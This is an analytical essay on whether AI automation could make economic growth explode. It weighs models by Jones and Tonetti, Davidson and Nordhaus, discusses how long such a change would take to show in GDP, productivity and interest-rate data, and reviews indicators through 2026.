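Jones and Tonetti take their baseline of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits for σ because firms in the data could also automate new tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. This is a good reason to think σ was below 1 in the past. But as the table shows, futures differ greatly even for values of σ between 0.3 and 0.75.

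### What automation has added since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. Firms replace workers with a machine when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do:

$$g_{TFP} = g_0 + s_K\,(g_M - g_H)$$

Here *g*₀ combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of progress, *s*ₖ is the share of income that goes to capital, and the bracket is how much faster machines improve than people each year. For American private business since 1950, the sum is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, so nearly all measured progress comes from machines improving faster than people.

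Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing kinds of machines improved as fast as they actually did. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, compared with its actual 42 percent in 2023. Further improvements to those machines would have added almost nothing to TFP, which would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023.

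Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum estimate for the lead of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and stopping automation might have cost almost nothing. The loss also varies with σ, from 57 percent of TFP growth at 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. Inventors would probably have put less effort into better machines if nobody could use them for new tasks. The 87 percent therefore shows how large automation's contribution could have been, but it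 is not a firm measurement.

### Two simulations of the future

In their simulations of future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation help research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, the historical pattern in private business continues. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

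| | History continues | Whole economy automates like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people, percentage points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start, percent a year | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero | very high but finite growth | infinite income around 2060 |

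If history continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than under constant growth. Slightly newer results in slides by Jones from May 2026 are similar for this simulation but show faster growth in the other, where it reaches 13 percent by 2040.

The simulation based on the computer sector starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The economy has not yet entered this scenario, so the simulation's date of 2060 stands for a point roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve at the computer industry's pace, whenever that happens.

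Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks machines can eventually do. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If past trends continue, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so steady growth over the coming decades would not show whether growth will later slow or explode.

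The slow simulation is much closer to an explosion than it looks. The strength of the whole feedback loop depends on a single number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where *n* is population growth. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 if history continues and 2.06 for the computer sector. With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, although the climb is extremely slow. With population growth of 0.3 percent it would reach only 5.7 percent. A model so close to the threshold cannot support a confident forecast that growth will stay finite.

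### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get much faster growth from a different model. They divide research into sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

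In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this explosion if firms automate tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's results are consistent with this, since output in their model also explodes when the whole economy automates like the computer sector. The disagreement is mostly about how fast automation will be.

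Software is the most likely place for a fast feedback loop, because better AI can start work on its own successor almost at once. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the percentage by which software improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. It plays the same role as γ for the whole economy. If AI does all the research, a 1 percent improvement in software also provides about 1 percent more research effort, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

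*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, compared with a γ of 0.32 for the American economy. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

Researchers infer *r* by comparing past growth in algorithm quality with growth in the resources used to improve algorithms, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. But a sudden jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI researchers would go far beyond past experience. Many of the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work or have to wait for earlier results, which could delay an explosion.

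Experiments also need computing power, and training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues still find an explosion plausible, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

Even explosive growth in software might not cause explosive growth in the economy. Infinite software would add only about 1 or 2 percent to GDP if it did only what software does now. Whether better AI can take over other work matters much more. New medicines still need trials, and new factories need materials and construction. Davidson and colleagues' result may therefore depend heavily on the assumption that AI also automates 5 percent of tasks outside software.

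Automating more research may also change which innovations firms pursue. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI first leads firms to combine ideas from distant fields. But as competitors innovate faster, each successful product earns profits for a shorter time, and beyond a certain level of automation, firms switch to smaller and safer improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because discoveries come more often, but its growth can slow if the improvements become small enough.

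### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so inventors cannot concentrate on the bottlenecks, and AI cannot improve itself faster than ideas in general advance. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, and allowing people and AI to work together on the same task. Better AI would then raise output even at tasks that people still do.

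The objection about bottlenecks is weaker than it first appears. Inventors already had good reasons to automate expensive work after 1950, so the historical pace partly reflects those efforts. The lack of self-improvement is a more serious gap, because the evidence for accelerating returns is strongest in software research. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

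The blog Bayesian Investor challenges any use of the historical pace. For most of the past 70 years, engineers had to design a machine for each task. AI with a general ability to learn could take over many tasks at about the same time, including the last ones in Jones and Tonetti's long tail. The blog predicts that robots will match typical workers at general labour around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Once people no longer do any of the weak-link tasks, constraints such as energy would limit growth instead.

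The argument about generality is strong. The data from Jones and Tonetti end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they would barely show the change. The timing is much less certain. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. To do all of these, a robot would need reliability and public trust as well as dexterity.

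### Land, energy and institutions

Natural resources could limit growth even if machines did all the work. The calculation that gave 24 percent growth assumes that natural resources' share of income stays at 5 percent. If each unit of output needs a fixed minimum of land or energy, the scarce resource takes a rising share of income and eventually stops growth, as human labour does in the weak-links model.

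But a resource limit may be far away. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew as fast as output, at 30 percent a year, it would take about 32 years to match that supply. This limit would eventually end a growth explosion, but it would not prevent one from starting. The speed at which people can build power stations, mines and factories is a more immediate limit, and the simple models mostly leave it out. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers reduce growth only slightly, but they do not rule out energy or land as obstacles.

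Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most other objections. Governments could restrict the training or use of advanced AI. But to prevent explosive growth everywhere, they would have to cooperate for a long time, even as AI became cheaper and the rewards for abandoning the restrictions grew. Narrower rules might still slow growth considerably. If the law requires a human nurse, teacher or electrician, that job remains a weak link however capable machines become.

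Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the economy. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, the effect on growth depends on how many tasks firms have actually automated, and firms may take years to reorganise around technology that already works, as they did with electric power. New companies built around AI could avoid some of this delay, but this would be harder for hospitals, courts and building sites.

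After weighing the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50 percent chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson estimated 30 percent in 2021, assuming sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Both figures are judgements rather than results of a model.

### The assumptions that divide the forecasts

Faster AI progress alone would not bring forecasters together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Much of that disagreement concerns substitution between tasks and the speed at which firms automate them. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula shows how the two interact:

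$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

*x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 is people's annual improvement and the 3 is current output growth, both in percent.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Φ if σ = 0.2 | Φ if σ = 0.3 | Φ if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical estimate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
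| 1.7% (historical estimate) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (computer sector) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

At the historical pace, growth explodes if σ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3. At the computer sector's pace, it explodes at every value in the table. The pace therefore seems to matter more than substitution within the range economists consider plausible, as long as machines can eventually do nearly every task. But growth can still take decades to explode when Φ is above 1, and it takes about 40 years even when Φ is 2.

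Whether growth explodes also depends on the returns to research. With a β of 2.8 instead of 3 and everything else unchanged, Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation would have a Φ of about 1.02 and would eventually explode. The published estimate of 3.1 by Bloom and colleagues would lower Φ to 0.92. Both values of β are well within the uncertainty about how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the next few decades, the returns to software research probably matter more, because they could speed up automation. The historical pace of automation is a poor guide to the future if *r* is above 1 and AI can turn better software into physical work, but it may remain a good guide for a long time if experiments, robots or institutions hold AI back.

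## What observations would tell the trends apart, and what do they show so far?

If American growth rose permanently from 2 to 3 percent a year, economists would need about 16 years of GDP figures to be reasonably sure of it. They would need about two years to detect a rise to 5 percent. Growth up to late 2026 looks much like the old trend, with some recovery in productivity. The clearest change so far is inside AI companies, where AI systems do a growing share of the research.

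### How long a change in growth takes to show

Recessions and recoveries move annual growth up and down by about 2 percentage points, and averaging over several years removes only part of this noise. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, an average over *n* years has a standard error of σ/√*n*. A lasting change of size Δ therefore reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after

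$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

years. With σ at 2 and Δ at 1, that is 16 years. Even then there is only about an even chance of detecting the change, because noise is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. An 80 percent chance takes about twice as long.

| Lasting change in annual growth, percentage points | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
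|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 129 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A standard deviation of 2 points is about right. In official figures for 2000 to 2024, annual growth of US GDP had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and using that figure would shorten the 16 years to 13. Most of the variation comes from the slumps of 2009 and 2020 and the rebound of 2021. Without those three years, the standard deviation falls to about 0.9 points, and a one-point rise in growth would show in little more than three years. An economist who knows why output collapsed in 2020 can reasonably discount that year, so could detect a rise sooner than the formula implies if there is no new recession.

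The formula also treats each year's growth as independent of the other years'. If a good year makes the next one more likely to be good, with a correlation of 0.3, the wait lengthens from 16 years to about 30. If the economy makes up lost ground after a slump, good and bad years partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.2 shortens the wait to about 11 years. As the tests on American income showed, economists still disagree about how far the economy returns to its old trend. The old average is also uncertain, and estimating it from 75 years of data lengthens the original 16-year wait to 20.

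Gradual changes are much harder to detect than sudden ones. Suppose growth rises or falls by *b* percentage points every year. A line fitted to *n* years of growth rates shows that slope at two standard errors only after about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{48\,\sigma^{2}}{b^{2}}\right)^{1/3}$$

years. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which automation keeps its historical pace, growth climbs from 2 to 2.5 percent in about 50 years, and the slope would take some 120 years to detect. The slow decline that additive growth implies for output per worker, about 0.02 points a year, would take about 80. But if the whole economy automated like the computer industry, growth would climb so steeply that 13 years would be enough.

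GDP growth can therefore show a fast acceleration within a few years, but it cannot distinguish constant growth from a slow acceleration or a slow decline within a working lifetime. It's also a poor measure of AI's effect over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite two 2024 estimates of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over that period. Daron Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, even the higher figure would take 33 years to detect.

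Forecasters can change their minds before the evidence is statistically significant. With the same noise, a single year of 5 percent growth is about three times as probable if the underlying rate is 5 percent as if it is 2 percent. Two such years in a row would be about nine times as probable. But American growth passed 6 percent in 2021 because output had fallen the year before, so a fast year is informative only if it doesn't follow a slump.

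### Nordhaus's tests

Other parts of the economy might change before growth does. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what economists should expect to see if information technology were about to cause explosive growth. William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for work on climate economics, uses a model in which output comes from labour and a kind of capital that improves rapidly. Output then grows at the rate

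$$g_Y = \alpha\left(h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

- α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income.
- *h* is the rate at which capital becomes more productive.
- *s* is the share of output that people invest, and *Y/K* is output per unit of capital.
- *n* is the growth rate of the workforce.

If businesses can easily substitute capital for labour, meaning an elasticity of substitution above 1, α rises towards 1 as capital improves. Labour's contribution to growth then shrinks towards zero, and growth approaches *h* + *sY/K*. Output per unit of capital rises at the rate *h*, so growth keeps accelerating. In one simulation, Nordhaus sets *h* at 10 percent a year and the elasticity at 1.25, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Growth passes 20 percent a year, which Nordhaus counts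 as the singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent.

The model suggests six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: estimates are too close to 1 to tell |
| Productivity growth rises | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s |
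| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but at the recent pace it reaches 80 percent only around 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but they would take more than a century to dominate |
| Official statistics miss fast productivity growth | No: productivity did not speed up in the industries that use information technology |

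Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The result on productivity is the most convincing, since every theory of explosive growth requires faster productivity growth. The dates in the table are much weaker evidence. They come from extending recent trends in a straight line, although the model predicts that capital's share will rise along a curve. They also rest on the assumption that machines will replace people gradually. If AI suddenly became able to do most jobs, none of these indicators would have shown much sign of it beforehand.

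Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's results, raise similar doubts. One argues that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with stronger assumptions than Roodman's. Another accepts the results as evidence against an early singularity, but thinks that someone relying only on such economic arguments should still give it a meaningful probability. This participant also argues that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which alone should delay Roodman's projected date by at least 20 to 40 years.

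### The same indicators in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's approach every month with twelve indicators. It keeps productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital, and drops the other three. Economists can't measure two of them reliably and often enough. The third, the ratio of capital to output, could move either way, because businesses may accumulate machines before they produce much, and later get ever more output from each one. In Nordhaus's equation, output per unit of capital rises as growth takes off, which supports this objection.

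The lab compares each indicator with what its behaviour between 1997 and 2019 would lead one to expect. It fits a trend to those years, simulates many possible paths after 2019 that stay around the trend's 2010 level, and checks where the actual figure falls among them. A figure above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, the results were:

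| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with other research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of TFP and of output per hour; energy use; two measures of how far capital does all the work in a supply chain |

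Six of the twelve indicators reached a mild or strong rating, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the lab holds the baseline at its 2010 level, so any indicator that was already rising slowly will eventually reach a strong rating without accelerating. In its notes, the lab describes both strong results as continuations of old upward trends. These two results are evidence of a long shift towards capital and software, which began well before modern AI.

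The supply-chain measures are more closely tied to the theory of explosive growth. They count how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, including the capital used by every supplier. In electronics, a share of 100 percent would mean that machines made more machines with no human work at any stage, which is the loop that models of explosive growth depend on. The electronics share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is lower than it was earlier this century. I would give these two measures more weight than the overall capital share, which can also rise because of rents or larger profits.

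Labour's share of output in American business outside farming nevertheless fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The remaining 47.3 percent is a generous measure of capital's share. At the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, a little under half a percentage point a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in the mid-2090s, close to the original date. So far, it has roughly followed the old trend.

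### Growth and productivity through the third quarter of 2026

U.S. growth has been unusually uneven. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the annual rate rose from 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 4 percent in the second, then fell to 0.2 percent by the end of the year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 2.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent for the third.

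Although the third quarter's annual rate was 4.3 percent, output grew only about 2.2 percent over the last four quarters, and somewhat less per person. The bureau had also revised the third-quarter rate up from 3.4 percent a month earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the bureau later raised to 2.2. Each revision is nearly as large as the lasting rise in growth that would take 16 years to detect, although a change of 0.9 points in one quarter's annual rate changes output by only about 0.2 percent.

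Faster investment was one of the main reasons for the strong growth in the third quarter, so part of that growth came from spending on new buildings and equipment rather than from what they produce. Such spending adds to growth only while it keeps increasing.

Investment as a share of output is still worth watching because it determines how fast people can build AI workers if AI becomes good enough to replace human workers. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are already investing more, relative to American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This investment makes it easier for growth to accelerate later, but companies can also invest heavily in a technology that disappoints.

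Productivity separates the trends better than GDP because it leaves out changes in hours worked. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.4 percent.

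The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages productivity growth over whole business cycles, which reduces the noise. Productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has grown by 2.3 percent a year since, compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The recent increase only brings growth back to its long-run rate, and it isn't yet statistically distinguishable from growth in the previous cycle. Even if annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, the 0.8-point gap between the two periods is little more than one standard error.

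The same figures allow a rough comparison of constant and additive growth. Extending the 1947–2007 average would have predicted productivity growth of about 2.3 percent a year after 2007. Philippon's additive model, in which TFP rises by a steady amount, implies about 1.35 percent, including the effect of the extra capital that people build as TFP rises. Actual growth through the third quarter of 2026 averaged 1.8 percent, about halfway between the two forecasts, and neither missed by as much as two standard errors. In 2019 the additive forecast looked clearly better. If productivity keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year for another decade, the constant-growth forecast will look better again, unless the additive model allows for another break in trend.

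None of this is evidence for explosive growth, because a technology that spread like electricity would produce the same recovery, and post-pandemic changes unrelated to AI might too.

### Automation inside and outside AI companies

The measures closest to AI development have moved most. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that its AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

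According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 could complete only research tasks that take a human expert seconds, while the best ones now complete tasks that take hours or days. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive at work.

If people simply moved to the 74 percent of the work that AI can't yet do on its own, research would become about 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still direct. Anthropic's figures are evidence for the first step of the feedback loop in models of accelerating growth, in which AI takes over research work. But they come from one company, and they measure how much of the work AI does rather than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues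 judge that the productivity gains are still too small to start a self-sustaining acceleration, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching that point.

Even a faster pace wouldn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because that depends on whether *r*, the return to software research, is above 1. Observers can't calculate *r* without knowing how much research effort has risen. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates would require companies to disclose how they divide their research budgets among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They also cite tentative extrapolations that by the middle of 2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months, which both sides can check long before GDP data could settle the question.

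Research output per unit of effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, falls when effort grows faster than results. It could keep falling even during a growth explosion if companies ran millions of AI researchers whose discoveries became steadily harder to make. Progress per human researcher is a better signal. It has declined for decades, and a sustained rise across many fields would mean that machines had started to replace the population growth that semi-endogenous theory relies on.

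Growth in computing power alone is poor evidence of acceleration, because computing power grew enormously while income kept growing at 2 percent a year. A rising share of total income going to computing would be better evidence, since it would mean that businesses were using computers for work they couldn't automate before. The closest current measure, information-processing equipment's share of all business equipment, has risen only modestly. In the Stanford lab's data, it has recently returned to its level of the early 2000s.

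Firms' plans suggest that AI will spread slowly outside the AI companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that about a quarter of individual users use AI every day. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. The 4 percent figure covers only whether firms use AI at all, so it is little evidence of how much work AI does in firms that already have it.

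The share of tasks that machines perform would be the most direct test of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, but it is very hard to measure precisely enough. They estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023. After five years, that share would be about 82.6 percent at the historical pace and about 84.5 percent at the computer industry's pace. A difference of about two percentage points is too small to detect reliably with a measure that depends on a chatbot's judgement of what counts as a task. Economists would do better to follow a fixed list of jobs that people still did in 2023, such as rewiring an old building, and record when firms first use machines for them routinely.

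### Forecasts and interest rates

Expectations can change long before output does, but they are weaker evidence because the people who hold them have mostly seen the same data. The growth forecasts in the long-run survey that Davidson cites averaged 2.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the forecasts followed a normal distribution, growth above 5 percent would have a 1-in-250 chance, and growth of 30 percent would be practically impossible. But the organisers never asked about such outcomes, and these low probabilities come from the statistical method as much as from the experts. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.

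The experts in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, so evidence of how highly capable models affect output at companies already using them should change their forecasts more than news of better models would.

Financial markets offer another measure of expectations, and investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have formalised an argument that expected explosive growth should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the standard model of saving, the real rate is

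$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, each additional point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. Suppose investors became certain that growth would be 2 percent for five years and 30 percent for the five after that. The average would rise from 2 to 16 percent, and so the ten-year real rate should rise by 14 points.

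Yields on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The lab rated them as mild evidence of transformation in July 2026, after rating them neutral in an earlier version of its tracker. Investors as a group don't think explosive growth is likely within ten years.

The argument is much less informative about small probabilities. If investors gave the same explosive path a 10 percent chance, and otherwise expected steady growth of 2 percent, the ten-year real rate would be

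$$r = \rho - \frac{1}{10}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-0.2} + 0.1\,e^{-1.6}\right)$$

which is only about 0.8 points higher than without that chance. However explosive the growth, a 10 percent chance of it can never add more than about 1.05 points in this model, because savers still need their savings in the other nine cases out of ten. At even odds, the rise would be 4.7 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation risk can easily hide or imitate a movement of 0.8 points, so present yields are compatible with a one-in-ten chance of an explosion by the mid-2030s. They also contain almost no information about the second half of the century.

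Even a large rise in rates would be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up whether or not those centres later transform the economy. Expectations of explosive growth could also fail to raise rates. The formula depends on the growth of savers' own consumption, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Investors may also be wrong about AI, and a trader who expects explosive growth in 2040 and bets on higher interest rates may lose money for years before others agree. I would therefore treat low rates as moderate evidence against a growth explosion in the next decade, and a future rise of one or two percentage points as weak evidence for one.

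### What each trend predicts

The predictions below cover roughly the next ten years unless the table gives another period. The additive growth predictions assume that the yearly gain in TFP doesn't jump again, and the accelerating growth predictions assume that AI causes the acceleration.

| Observation | Constant growth | Additive growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US GDP per person | About 2 percent a year | About 1.2 percent a year | Above 4 percent if all industries automate like computing, but barely above 2 percent at the historical pace |
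| Growth of output per hour | Stays near 2.2 percent a year | Falls back below 1.5 percent | Rises from one business cycle to the next |
| Yearly gain in TFP | Grows in proportion to TFP | Stays the same size | Grows faster than TFP |
| Capital's share of income | Roughly stable | Roughly stable | Rises faster than the half point a year seen since 2000 |
| Capital's share of the whole electronics supply chain | Roughly stable | Roughly stable | Rises towards 100 percent |
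| Investment as a share of output | Roughly stable once AI investment levels off | Roughly stable once AI investment levels off | Keeps rising as people build more AI workers and robots |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over | About 1.7 percent a year | No specific prediction | 4 percent a year or more, if the acceleration is fast |
| Technological progress per human researcher | Keeps falling | Falls somewhat faster | Rises across many fields |
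| Share of total income that goes to computing | No lasting rise | No lasting rise | Rises as businesses use computers for new kinds of work |
| Ten-year real interest rates | No lasting trend | Drift slightly down | Rise by several points once investors think an explosion is likely |
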